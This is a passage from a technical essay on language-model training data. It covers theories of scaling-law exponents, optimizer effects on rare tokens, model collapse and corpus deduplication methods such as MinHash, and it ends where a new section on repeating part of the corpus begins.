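The theory is more useful if $a$ can be measured separately from the loss curve. Takahira and colleagues used a compression algorithm to estimate $\beta$ at about 0.8 for corpora of up to billions of tokens, with little variation between languages. Dębowski calculates that this implies $a = 0.25$ and exponents of 0.20 for data and 0.25 for parameters. Kaplan and colleagues measured only 0.095 for data and 0.076 for parameters. Ten times the data would cut the excess loss by 37% with the predicted exponent, compared with about 20% with the measured one.

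The simple theory also requires the data exponent to be smaller than the parameter exponent, because $a/(1+a)$ is always less than $a$. Kaplan and colleagues found the opposite order. Hoffmann and colleagues found 0.28 for data and 0.34 for parameters, which fits better, since $a = 0.34$ predicts a data exponent of 0.25. But Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the Chinchilla data in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) and got about 0.37 for data and 0.35 for parameters, which reverses the order again. Estimates this unstable are weak evidence for or against the theory. Dębowski himself concludes that theoretical derivations probably can't account for the full variety of measured exponents.

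The patterns can't just be words. The Zipf exponent of about 1.05 for *Moby Dick* would make $a$ only 0.05, so ten times the data would reduce the excess loss by 10%, a much smaller reduction than either Kaplan et al. or Hoffmann et al. found. Nobody has a list of the patterns that a language model learns, or of the subpopulations in Feldman's theory, so researchers often infer $a$ from the loss curve that it is supposed to explain.

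Gu and colleagues' experiments with invented biographies give a partly independent estimate of $a$. In the capacity argument, the rarest pattern a model holds has a frequency proportional to $N^{-(1+a)}$. Gu and colleagues measured an exponent of 1.15, which implies an $a$ of about 0.15. This is within the range of published parameter exponents, but it comes from artificial facts mixed into web text.

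### Explanations without a tail of patterns

In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predict the data exponent without a list of patterns. In their theory, the main benefit of more data is that a model can use context from further back in the text, not that it learns rarer items.

The correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance $d$ between them, roughly as $d^{-s}$. A corpus of $D$ tokens gives a noisy estimate of this correlation, with an error proportional to $D^{-1/2}$. The model can therefore detect correlations only up to the distance where $d^{-s}$ equals the noise, which is $d^* = D^{1/(2s)}$. Separately, the unpredictability of the next token, given the previous $d$ tokens, falls toward its floor as $d^{-h}$. If the model makes good use of all the context up to $d^*$, then

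$$L(D) - E \propto (d^*)^{-h} = D^{-h/(2s)}$$

Cagnetta and colleagues measured $h$ and $s$ for TinyStories (short stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) and WikiText (Wikipedia articles). They then trained small GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style models from scratch on different amounts of this text.

| Corpus | Entropy exponent $h$ | Correlation exponent $s$ | Predicted data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
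| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

The measured learning curves were consistent with both predictions. The theory also predicts how the loss at each context length changes with the amount of data. Rescaling the curves for different context lengths as the theory prescribes made them approximately coincide. This is a harder test than matching one slope, and the versions of the tail theory described above have no comparable result on natural text.

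The estimate of $h$ is not fully independent, because Cagnetta and colleagues had to obtain it from the losses of trained models, as direct counting is impossible for long contexts. Still, quite different types of model gave consistent values, which suggests that $h$ is a property of the text. The range of the test is a bigger limitation. Even with the most data, the usable context was only a few tens of tokens, whereas current models train on trillions of tokens and can use contexts of more than 100,000. The theory also makes no prediction about parameters.

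Its exponent for TinyStories implies that ten times the data cuts excess loss by 35%, almost the same as the tail theory gives with $a = 0.24$. A loss curve alone therefore can't distinguish the two explanations. They also overlap, since the fall in unpredictability as context grows is another form of Hilberg's hypothesis.

If one exponent held at all lengths, Dębowski's argument would make the data exponent equal to $h$, which is 0.325 for TinyStories. The measured curve is much flatter. This doesn't decisively refute the argument, because $h$ describes contexts of tens of tokens within a document, while the argument concerns what a model learns from a whole corpus.

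*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli et al., 2026) reports power-law scaling in models trained on artificial sequences without explicit power-law structure, such as random walks on graphs. A random walk moves from one point of a network to a connected point, so the model has to learn which points are connected. This shows that heavy tails aren't necessary for scaling laws, although they could still determine the exponent for natural text.

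In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Yizhou Liu and colleagues (2025) attribute errors to overlap between stored features, as in the interference account of recall. They reject the premise that a model's remaining loss comes mainly from patterns it has no room to store. In their model, loss depends on the square of the typical overlap, and this square is about $1/w$ in a network with $w$ dimensions. When overlap is strong, this holds for many distributions of feature frequency, including ones without a power law. If depth increases in proportion to width, parameters grow roughly as $w^3$ and the excess loss falls as parameters to the power of −1/3, close to the Chinchilla exponent. When overlap is weak, loss follows a power law only if the feature frequencies do.

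Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025), in *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality*, argue that the data alone isn't responsible. They study the spectra of the matrices inside trained networks, which describe how strongly a matrix acts in different directions. These spectra often have heavy tails even when the individual entries of the matrices don't. In their theory, the tails come from correlations in the data together with the training process and the structure of the model. They point out that different architectures trained on the same data have different power laws in their weights, which shouldn't happen if the data alone determined those power laws. But this evidence concerns weights, and networks whose weights follow different power laws could still have similar loss exponents.

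Heavy tails are sufficient for scaling laws in simple models but not necessary in general. The best quantitative prediction so far of the data exponent for real language models comes from context and correlations, though only on small corpora. More than one mechanism could operate at once. For example, longer usable context might account for much of the gain from data, while overlap between features limits what a network of a given size can do.

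### How optimizers treat rare tokens

The derivations for data and parameters assume that training runs until the model has learned everything it can. Real training stops earlier, and how well the model has learned rare tokens by then depends on the optimizer, the rule for updating parameters.

Plain gradient descent changes each parameter in proportion to its gradient, which measures how quickly the loss changes with that parameter. A pattern that accounts for a small share of the loss produces a small gradient and therefore slow progress. If the patterns don't interfere with each other, the unlearned part of pattern $k$ after $t$ steps is roughly

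$$q_k(t) = e^{-\lambda p_k t}$$

for some constant $\lambda$. The time needed to learn a pattern is then inversely proportional to its frequency. At $a = 0.24$, the pattern of rank 1,000 takes about 5,200 times as many steps as the most common one. The frontier advances as $t^{1/(1+a)}$, so the excess loss falls with training time as $t^{-a/(1+a)}$, the same exponent as for data. Zou and colleagues base their scaling law for computation on similar assumptions about gradient descent.

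Most language models instead train with Adam or one of its variants. Adam divides each parameter's update by a running measure of the size of that parameter's gradients, so a parameter with consistently small gradients can still change at a reasonable rate.

In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024), Kunstner and colleagues separated the training loss by word frequency. Under gradient descent, the loss fell much more slowly on rare words than on common ones, while Adam reduced it on both. They also reproduced the gap between the optimizers on images by giving the categories a heavy-tailed distribution. This is strong evidence that the distribution contributes to the gap, though it may not be the only cause. In *Why Transformers Need Adam* (2024), Zhang and colleagues attribute Adam's advantage to large differences in curvature between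 parts of the network.

Kunstner and Bach (2025) calculated the size of the effect for a simple model that predicts each token from the previous one. They used sign descent, which moves every parameter by the same amount regardless of the size of its gradient, as a stand-in for Adam. With a Zipf exponent of 1, the number of steps gradient descent needs to reach a given relative error grows almost in proportion to vocabulary size, while the number sign descent needs grows only as the square root of vocabulary size. A vocabulary 100 times as large would therefore need nearly 100 times as many steps with gradient descent but about 10 times as many with sign descent.

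Muon, a newer optimizer, treats each weight matrix as a whole and gives all directions in its update about equal strength, which prevents a few common patterns from dominating. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, found that Muon learned rare classes better than Adam on heavy-tailed data. Most of its advantage came from the parts of the network that they regard as storing associations, such as those between a name and a fact.

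The same corpus can produce different loss curves with different optimizers. A theory based only on the data distribution describes what a model could eventually learn, but it must also account for the optimizer to predict how much computation that learning takes.

### Training without the tail

If rare patterns account for most of the remaining loss, removing them from the training data should stop the loss from improving. Training on model-generated text is one way to test this, because such text tends to lack rare patterns. A model can't reliably produce facts it never learned, and common sampling methods discard unlikely tokens.

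Random sampling alone can quickly remove a tail, as the million-item example shows. The first sample of a million draws contains about 217,000 distinct items. Suppose that a model that perfectly imitates this sample generates a second million draws, a model that perfectly imitates the second sample generates a third, and so on. An item that appears once in a sample has a 37% chance of being absent from the next, and an absent item can never return. The second sample has about 157,000 distinct items and the tenth about 58,000. By the tenth sample, the missing items account for 27% of the original probability, up from 15% after the first.

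Shumailov and colleagues (2024) called this degradation "model collapse" in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They distinguish an early stage, in which the model loses the tail, from a late stage, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original distribution. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text and then trained each successor on text from the previous model. Performance on real text worsened over the generations, but only slightly when they kept 10% of the original data in each round.

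Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *A Tale of Tails*, derived the effect on scaling laws. If generated text contains only patterns up to rank $K$, the loss on real text above its usual floor behaves as

$$L - E \approx A\,n^{-a/(1+a)} + B\,K^{-a}$$

with constants $A$ and $B$. The first term shrinks as the amount of generated text grows, while the second stays the same, so the curve flattens out. If the generator learned from $n_0$ real samples, $K$ is proportional to $n_0^{1/(1+a)}$, and the second term is proportional to $n_0^{-a/(1+a)}$. Apart from constants, unlimited text from the generator is then worth no more than the real text it learned from. Dohmatob and colleagues report supporting experiments on an arithmetic task and on text generated with Llama 2.

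These results depend on replacing real data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) argues that developers are more likely to add generated text to their existing data than to replace it. The paper proves that, in a linear model, test error keeps growing if each generation of data replaces the last. If the data accumulates, the error never exceeds $\pi^2/6$ (about 1.64) times its original bound. Experiments with language models, images and molecules showed the same contrast.

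The reply is convincing about collapse, but keeping old data doesn't add missing items from the tail. In the million-item example, an accumulating corpus keeps the original 217,000 items but still lacks the 783,000 that the first sample missed. Those have to come from new real data or some other source of information. A generator can also help by deriving consequences of what it has learned or by having a program check its answers, but the example includes neither.

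The experiments support the claim that the tail contributes to the loss, but they are weaker evidence that its exponent sets the scaling law. Generated text differs from real text in other ways too, including any errors the model makes and any long-range correlations it fails to reproduce. Selecting real data avoids some of this problem. Sorscher and colleagues (2022) showed, in theory and in experiments, that careful selection can make loss fall faster than a power law. The exponent for a raw corpus is therefore not a fixed limit on what a developer can achieve with better data.

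### The acceleration in 2026

Scaling laws relate loss to resources, but progress over time also depends on how quickly those resources and the methods for using them improve. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published unusual data on this progress in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which reports the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models on held-out text from the company's own code. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so log-perplexity is the loss itself.

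The evaluation organization METR analysed these data, which cover 13 models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) report that the fitted loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it.

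A fixed power law doesn't predict such a change on its own. Under a power law, the yearly fall in loss equals the exponent times the remaining excess loss times the yearly growth in the logarithm of resources. If the exponent and the excess loss stay about the same, a slope 7.1 times as steep requires that logarithm to grow 7.1 times as fast, so resources that had been doubling every year would have to grow about 137-fold a year. "Resources" here can include better methods equivalent to more data or computation. The held-out text was the same for every model, so a change in the test distribution can't explain the break.

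A burst of ordinary progress might be the explanation. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, notes that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released a model in about March 2026 that combined two years of research. Several larger training runs could have followed in quick succession. gw doesn't claim that this definitely happened, but considers it the explanation to prefer unless a better one is found. It requires only a delay in using better methods and more computation, not a change in the scaling law.

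Separate evidence indicates that better data and better models both reduce the computation needed to reach a given benchmark score. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with public corpora and training recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025. At their largest scale, improvements in data had reduced this computation by a factor of 12.0, and improvements in models by a factor of 3.7. They caution that careful data selection may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from a wider range of text. They also note that many model improvements matter mainly because they make much larger training runs possible, a benefit that small experiments don't measure.

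The OpenAI series has its own weaknesses. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions that the held-out set is small and that a tokenizer change after GPT-4 may have affected the comparison. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. The series changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although OpenAI's released models improved greatly over that period through reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on that later stage.

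Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would have liked to see the same chart with training computation on the horizontal axis instead of dates. That would help show whether OpenAI moved faster along an existing scaling law or found a better one, since dates alone aren't enough to tell. In either case, the pace depended on more than the distribution of the text.

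## What counts as a duplicate

Developers usually describe a corpus by its token count, which includes every copy of repeated text. *Olmo 3* reports removing exact copies and then billions of documents that were similar but not identical. The amount of distinct text in a corpus therefore depends on how alike two documents must be to count as duplicates.

Exact duplicates have identical text. Near duplicates differ by small edits, such as a new date or a corrected typo. Semantic duplicates have the same content in different words or another language. A duplicate cluster is a group of documents that a method treats as copies of one another, and its size is the number of copies.

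### Identical documents and passages

To find exact duplicates, a program computes a hash of each document, a short code that depends on the whole text. Identical documents always get the same hash and different ones almost never do, so the program only has to look for repeated hashes. Elazar and colleagues hashed the documents of ten corpora, then repeated the count with a different random seed to check whether different texts had shared a hash. The counts matched for all of the more than 7 billion hashes.

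*K2-V2* (2025), a report on an open model from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of AI, describes a method that needs less memory. A Bloom filter is a row of bits that all start at 0, and each document sets a few of them to 1. If all of a new document's bits are already 1, the program discards it as a copy. The filter never misses a copy, but it sometimes discards a unique document, and the K2 team accepted an error rate of one in a thousand. This step reduced the corpus from 48.83 billion documents to 40.21 billion, so about 17% were surplus copies. The filter had room for only a billion documents, and the report calls the step "local", so the team probably checked the corpus in parts. If so, the step did not remove copies that were in different parts, and the true share of copies is higher.

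Exact matching misses duplicates that differ only trivially. *CMASS* (Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a set of tests for search agents, analyses ClimbMix, a training corpus of 553 million documents. The largest group of exact copies in ClimbMix consists of 6,377 documents that contain only the text of an empty box from a research portal. Another 1,624 documents have the same visible text but one fewer whitespace character, so exact matching puts them in a separate group.

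Hashing whole documents also misses a passage that appears in otherwise different documents. A suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there, can find it. Two copies of a passage start with the same text, so their positions end up together, and the program finds repeated passages by comparing neighbours. Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023), in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, cut out passages of more than 50 consecutive tokens that matched another passage exactly. The rest of the document stays in the corpus, sometimes with a gap in the middle. Sorting every position in a large corpus takes a lot of computation, so the *Olmo 3* team divided its remaining 9.8 billion documents into 56 parts and searched each part separately.

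### MinHash

The usual method for near duplicates, MinHash, compares documents by their shingles, which are overlapping runs of a few words or characters. With five-word shingles, "the cat sat on the mat" has two: "the cat sat on the" and "cat sat on the mat". The Jaccard similarity of two documents with shingle sets $A$ and $B$ is the number of shingles they share, divided by the number that appear in either:

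$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Ten billion documents form about $5 \times 10^{19}$ pairs, far too many to compare directly. MinHash finds the likely duplicates in three steps.

1. Use a hash function to give every shingle a random-looking number, and keep only the smallest number for each document. Among all the shingles in two documents, each is equally likely to have the smallest number. The two documents have the same minimum exactly when they share that shingle, which has probability $J$.
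2. Repeat this with other hash functions. FineWeb uses 112 of them, as does *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), which combines several multilingual corpora.
3. Divide the 112 minimums into 14 bands of 8. Two documents become a candidate pair if all 8 minimums agree in at least one band. The program finds these pairs by grouping documents with identical bands, so it never has to compare the rest.

All 8 minimums in a given band agree with probability $J^8$, and all 14 bands fail with probability $(1-J^8)^{14}$. The probability of catching the pair is therefore

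$$1-(1-J^8)^{14}$$

which is about 5% at a similarity of 0.5, 56% at 0.7 and 92% at 0.8.

Other teams use different settings. *Zyda-2* (Tokpanov, Glorioso and colleagues, 2024) combined several open corpora and searched for copies with 8 bands of 16 hashes. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a corpus of Polish text from before 1918, uses 8 bands of 8. The table shows how often each setting catches a pair.

| Corpus | Bands × hashes | J = 0.5 | J = 0.7 | J = 0.8 | J = 0.9 |
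|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 14 × 8 | 5% | 56% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| Wieszcz-XIX | 8 × 8 | 3% | 38% | 77% | 99% |
| Zyda-2 | 8 × 16 | under 0.1% | 3% | 20% | 81% |
| ClimbMix | 73 × 7 | 44% | 99.8% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

A pair with a similarity of 0.8 is almost certain to be caught in ClimbMix but has only one chance in five in Zyda-2. Penedo and colleagues describe RefinedWeb's 9,000 hashes as 20 buckets of 450, but under the formula, that setting would miss almost every pair with a similarity of 0.95 or less. They presumably used 450 buckets of 20, which catches over 99% of pairs at 0.8.

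Measured similarity also depends on the length of the shingles. Changing one word in the middle of a 100-word document alters five of its 96 five-word shingles, which lowers the similarity to 0.90. With the 13-word shingles used in *K2-V2*, the same change lowers it to 0.74. Duplicate rates from different corpora are therefore hard to compare unless the settings match.

Some teams check candidate pairs before removing anything. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues computed each pair's exact similarity and counted those at 0.7 or above as duplicates. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* requires a similarity of 0.8 but estimates it from the share of matching hashes, an estimate that is typically off by about 0.04 with 112 hashes.

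The program then links all matching pairs into clusters, which can group quite different documents. Suppose each yearly edition of a staff list replaces a ninth of the previous edition's shingles. Consecutive editions have a similarity of 0.8, but the first and the tenth may have nothing in common. All ten still end up in one cluster, and the usual rule keeps only one document per cluster. *Olmo 3* guarded against this by comparing every pair in clusters of fewer than 500 documents and applying a stricter MinHash setting to larger ones.

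### Matching by meaning

A translation shares almost no shingles with the original, so finding it requires a different method. An embedding model turns each document into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how close two vectors are in direction. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

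*ManufactuBERT* (2025), a language model for manufacturing, uses an embedding method called SemDeDup to find duplicates. After MinHash removed the more obvious copies, the team embedded the remaining documents, divided the vectors into 1,000 groups, and compared documents only within each group. They removed any document within a distance of 0.15 of another. Together, MinHash and SemDeDup removed about 80% of the documents, leaving 4.5 million.

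The similarity cut-off is a judgement about how much difference in content to ignore. Reports of two football matches with different results may have very similar vectors. Comparing embeddings also finds only the kinds of equivalence that the embedding model has learned. For example, a model trained only on English may not place a French translation near its original.

### Hard cases

No single method finds everything that a reader might call a copy.

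| Case | Whole-document hash | MinHash | Suffix array | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page crawled twice, unchanged | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| News agency story in several newspapers | Rarely | If most of the text is the same | Yes | Usually |
| Licence at the end of different documents | No | No | Yes | No |
| Short template with new numbers | No | Sometimes | Only long fixed passages | Usually |
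| Translation | No | No | No | With a multilingual model |
| Two independent accounts of an event | No | No | Only long shared quotations | Sometimes |

A page that the crawler visits twice is an exact duplicate if nothing has changed, and a near duplicate if only a date or comment count has. FineWeb was deduplicated only within each snapshot, so an unchanged page can appear once for every snapshot that includes it. Penedo and colleagues had a similar problem with RefinedWeb because they had to divide it into 100 parts and search each part separately. Two copies had about a 1% chance of falling into the same part, so the search mainly reduced large clusters. They also kept a list of web addresses and removed pages whose address had appeared in an earlier part, to catch pages that the crawler had revisited. This can also remove new text, since a newspaper's front page has the same address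 every day.

When fifty newspapers print the same agency story, each may add its own headline or a local paragraph. MinHash usually finds these versions, but a version with only the first half of the story has a similarity of about 0.5 to the full text, and FineWeb's setting catches just 5% of such pairs. These partial copies are common enough to matter. *Wieszcz-XIX* reports that a separate check, run after near duplicates were removed, found that about 6% of 2,944 documents sampled for testing were at least half contained in the training text.

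A strict rule can do the most harm to the tail when documents share a licence or a template. Losing repeated licence text matters little, and a suffix array can remove it while keeping the rest of the document. But a templated document may be the only source of the facts it contains. *Wiki Dumps to Training Corpora* (2026) uses MinHash to remove templated Wikipedia articles in South Slavic languages, on the grounds that they took little effort to write. If a hundred such articles each give the population of a different village, keeping only one deletes the other 99 figures.

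MinHash is also more likely to catch copies of a template when the template is long. If two 100-word pages differ in three separate words, their similarity is 0.73 and FineWeb's setting catches them 69% of the time. If the pages are 1,000 words long, it is practically certain to catch them. The phone-lookup pages in C4 survived because C4's makers had removed only exact repeats.

A translation repeats the facts of the original but also gives the model practice in another language. The K2 team included European Parliament debates in which each document presents the same passage in several languages, one after another. A filter that removed translations would remove the parallel passages that make these documents useful.

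Articles written independently by two reporters about the same event will usually share names and perhaps a quotation, but few five-word sequences. They are only partly semantic duplicates, because each probably has details the other lacks. Removing one would also reduce the number of times the corpus states the facts they share. This makes little difference for a widely reported event, but a rare fact could then appear too few times for a model to learn it.

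### Cluster sizes and contents

A published duplicate rate can be either the share of documents that have a copy or the share that a developer would remove. In The Pile, a corpus of web pages, books, papers and code, Elazar and colleagues found that 139 million documents, or 66% of the total, had at least one exact copy. These documents form 64.6 million clusters of identical text, so keeping one document from each cluster would remove only 35% of the corpus. The Pile's makers had repeated some sources on purpose. Among the image captions in LAION-2B-en, 54% have a copy, and keeping one from each cluster would remove 39%.

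Cluster sizes are also heavy-tailed, with many small clusters and a few very large ones. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues found that 39.6% of documents in ClimbMix had at least one duplicate, but only 3% had an exact one. Among documents with duplicates, the median had one copy, while the most heavily copied had thousands. Scanned books have a similar distribution. *Institutional Books* (2026) reports 51 million clusters of duplicate paragraphs, with an average size of 2.42. Of these, 186,069 contain 11 to 100 paragraphs, 1,376 contain 101 to 1,000, and 85 contain more than 1,000.

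The largest clusters are mostly junk. The table gives examples from several corpora, including OSCAR and DCLM, which come from Common Crawl, and RedPajama, an open reproduction of the training data for Meta's LLaMA model.

| Corpus | A very large cluster | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| OSCAR | Message telling visitors to register before logging in | 1.8 million |
| LAION-2B-en | The caption "Front Cover" | 1 million |
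| DCLM | Apparent advertising | nearly 1 million |
| RedPajama | Template for a plant-name entry | 213,900 |
| ClimbMix | Empty box from a research portal | 6,377 |

The DCLM example comes from Zyphra, the company that made Zyda-2. Zyphra found that large clusters contained mainly advertisements and licence templates. In *Institutional Books*, the two largest clusters are notices about library fines, and the next several are badly scanned tables. ClimbMix also has 3,424 documents that consist of the word "Cats" and 1,968 that read "emergency plumber". Very short documents are the most likely to match exactly. About 20% of ClimbMix documents under 32 tokens have an exact duplicate, compared with 0.3% of those over 16,384 tokens. A repeated caption is weaker evidence of duplication than a repeated page, because many different pictures could share the caption "Front Cover".

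Smaller clusters often contain better text. *K2-V2* reports that they are typically successive versions of a page that someone maintains, such as a staff list, while clusters of 1,000 or more usually contain disclaimers and terms of use. The number of copies can thus indicate either that people found a page worth keeping or that a company reused the same text in many places.

The order of processing also affects what remains. Tokpanov and colleagues found that about 80% of both DCLM and FineWeb-Edu consisted of duplicates of other documents in the same dataset, because their makers had not removed copies across the whole corpus. The most frequent duplicate in DCLM was spam, despite the dataset's strict quality filter. Quality scores often varied widely within a cluster of duplicates even though the text differed only slightly, which suggests either that the quality classifier was unreliable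 or that MinHash had grouped documents that were not really copies.

### Duplicates from the model's side

All these methods define duplicates without reference to the model that will train on them. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) argue that these definitions are incomplete, because two documents are redundant for training if they change the model's parameters in the same way. A strong model that already connects English and French may learn much the same thing from a text and its translation, while a weak model may learn quite different things from each.

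They tested this on 1,000 texts from a deduplicated version of FineWeb-Edu. They compared the direction of each text's gradient with that of the gradient for an altered version. Some versions were translations into Chinese, French or German. Others had random changes to 5% of the characters, 5% of the words missing, or every other letter capitalized. Pairs of unrelated English documents served as the baseline.

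In the smaller models, the gradients of a text and its translation were often no more alike than those of two unrelated English texts, so language affected the gradients more than content did. In stronger models, altered versions of a text were consistently closer to the original than unrelated texts were. The same change occurred during training, and larger models reached a given level of separation in fewer steps.

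This is good evidence that stronger models respond more to shared meaning. But even if a translation is closer to the original than an unrelated text is, it can still be far from equivalent to a second copy, which would have a cosine similarity of 1.

Kazdan and colleagues next asked how many close neighbours a document has as a corpus grows. They embedded about 192 million FineWeb-Edu documents, drew samples of 10,000 to 100 million, and measured the cosine similarity between each document and its nearest neighbour. If the vectors were spread evenly over a sphere in $d$ dimensions, the average gap between that similarity and 1 would shrink as $N^{-2/d}$ for $N$ documents. A power law fitted samples of up to about a million documents, but beyond 10 million the gap shrank much faster than this law predicted.

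Small samples showed few semantic duplicates because they rarely include both documents in a pair. Suppose a document has one close partner among the 192 million documents. A sample of one million that includes the document has only a 0.5% chance of also containing its partner, while a sample of 100 million has a 52% chance. A developer who checks a small sample will therefore miss most semantic duplicates, even if the full corpus has many.

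In a corpus of 44 million model-written documents, the break from the trend came at a sample about a tenth as large as in FineWeb-Edu. Kazdan and colleagues conclude that synthetic text is less diverse. But some of the difference may come from corpus size. The synthetic corpus is 4.4 times smaller, so a sample of a given size includes a larger share of it and is more likely to contain both members of a pair of near neighbours. If documents in both corpora had equally many near neighbours, this alone would make the break come about 4.4 times sooner. Near neighbours in an embedding are also not necessarily duplicates, and Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that their embedding model represents meaning imperfectly.

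### Small runs and limited pools

In the third part of the study, Kazdan and colleagues examined how repetition affects training. They made pools of 100,000 to 100 million unique documents and sampled training documents from them at random with replacement. They trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on these samples and compared them with models trained on almost entirely unique text.

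The smallest models did about as well as expected even with small pools, but the loss penalty grew rapidly for the larger ones. Developers often predict the result of a large training run from a series of small ones, so if repetition doesn't harm the small runs, the prediction for the large run will be too optimistic.

A formula with three fitted constants, $a$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, described the penalty well:

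$$\frac{L_K}{L_\infty} - 1 \approx \frac{a\,C^\beta}{K^\gamma}$$

Here $L_K$ is the loss after training on a pool of $K$ unique documents, $L_\infty$ is the loss with practically unlimited unique text, and $C$ is the training compute, which is the same for both. With this correction, predicted losses differed from measured ones by 0.77% on average. The fitted $\gamma$ was close to 1, so doubling the pool roughly halved the penalty.

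To apply the idea to a real corpus, in which some contents recur more than others, Kazdan and colleagues replace $K$ with an effective count. If content $z$ makes up a share $w_z$ of the documents, two random documents have the same content with probability $\sum_z w_z^2$. The effective count is the inverse of this:

$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_z w_z^2}$$

If there are a million contents with equal shares, $K_{\text{eff}}$ is a million. Let $\rho$ be the typical similarity between the gradients of two documents with the same content, after subtracting the average gradient over all documents, and suppose that documents with different content have unrelated gradients. Then $n$ documents provide about as much independent information about the direction of the next update as

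$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+\rho\,(n-1)/K_{\text{eff}}}$$

documents with no repeated content. With $n$ at 10 million and $K_{\text{eff}}$ at 1 million, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is about 5 million if $\rho$ is 0.1 and only 1 million if $\rho$ is 0.9. The same corpus can therefore be worth much less to a model that recognizes shared meaning. These values of $\rho$ are only illustrations.

The formula assumes that all contents are equally common, which is a serious limitation for web text. In the earlier example of a million items that follow Zipf's law, $K_{\text{eff}}$ is only about 126, because most coincidences between random draws involve the few most common items. With $\rho$ at 1, $n_{\text{eff}}$ could never exceed 126, although a sample of a million draws contains about 217,000 distinct items. The effective count is a useful measure of repetition in the head, but it gives almost no indication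 of how many rare facts the corpus contains.

The proposed way to estimate $K_{\text{eff}}$ has the same problem. Kazdan and colleagues embed a sample of $N$ training documents and use the average similarity of nearest neighbours to estimate $q$, the share of documents with a duplicate in the sample. They then calculate

$$K_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{N-1}{-\ln(1-q)}$$

In the paper's experiments, this worked almost as well as knowing the pool size, with an average error of 0.90% in the predicted loss. But every document in those pools was equally likely to be drawn. For 1,000 draws from the Zipf example, the formula implies that over 99.9% of draws have a duplicate, while the true figure is about 37%. The paper warns that a few very common contents can cause such an overestimate. Large clusters of boilerplate can have this effect, so a developer would need to remove them before using the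 estimate.

The weakest part of the evidence is that the training runs used exact repeats in place of semantic duplicates. Kazdan and colleagues could not afford to train models large enough to detect semantic duplicates well, and they describe exact repeats as a worst-case substitute. But two exact copies produce identical gradients in a model of any size, so these runs can't test whether semantic duplicates become more harmful as models improve.

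The larger models also trained on more documents, roughly in proportion to their parameters, so a model ten times as large went through the same pool about ten times as often. Kazdan and colleagues found that a simpler formula based only on this reuse could substantially underpredict the loss of the largest run with the smallest pool. Scale may therefore matter in some way besides reuse. Larger models may be more sensitive to meaning, or they may memorize repeated text more easily. Separating these explanations would require training large models on corpora with and without semantic duplicates, which they leave to future work.

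## Does removing duplicates help?

The usual argument for removing duplicates is that a model learns less from a page the second time, so the computation would be better used on a new page. Models are also much more likely to reproduce text word for word if it occurs many times in the training data, and heavy repetition of a few pages may worsen what they learn from all the others. There is good evidence for each of these claims, but they don't show that the best corpus has exactly one copy of every page. People copy some pages because they are worth reading, so removing the extra copies also changes the balance between good pages and bad ones.

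### Copies and verbatim memorization

In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) found a 61-word sentence that occurred more than 60,000 times in C4. Models trained on such data copied over 1% of their unprompted output verbatim from the training text. The researchers then removed near-copies and long repeated passages and trained new models, which reproduced memorized text about a tenth as often and needed fewer training steps to reach the same or better accuracy.

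The risk that a model will reproduce a passage grows much faster than the number of copies. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) found that models generated a passage with ten copies about 1,000 times as often, on average, as a passage with one. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues, 2023) tested reproduction more directly, by giving models the start of a training passage and checking whether they continued it exactly. The share of exact continuations rose roughly with the logarithms of the number of copies, model size and prompt length. A level of duplication that causes little copying in a small model can therefore cause a lot in a large one.

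Near-copies also add to memorization. In *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024), Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye found that an altered copy could contribute up to 0.8 times as much as an exact copy, and that heavily changed versions still had a substantial effect. The effect depended mainly on shared wording and much less on shared meaning. Ordinary deduplication leaves many such copies in place because MinHash often misses moderately similar pairs.

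All of this evidence gives developers a strong reason to remove copies if their main concern is private or copyrighted text. But removing copies of a page also lowers the frequency of every fact on it.

### Repeating a small part of the corpus

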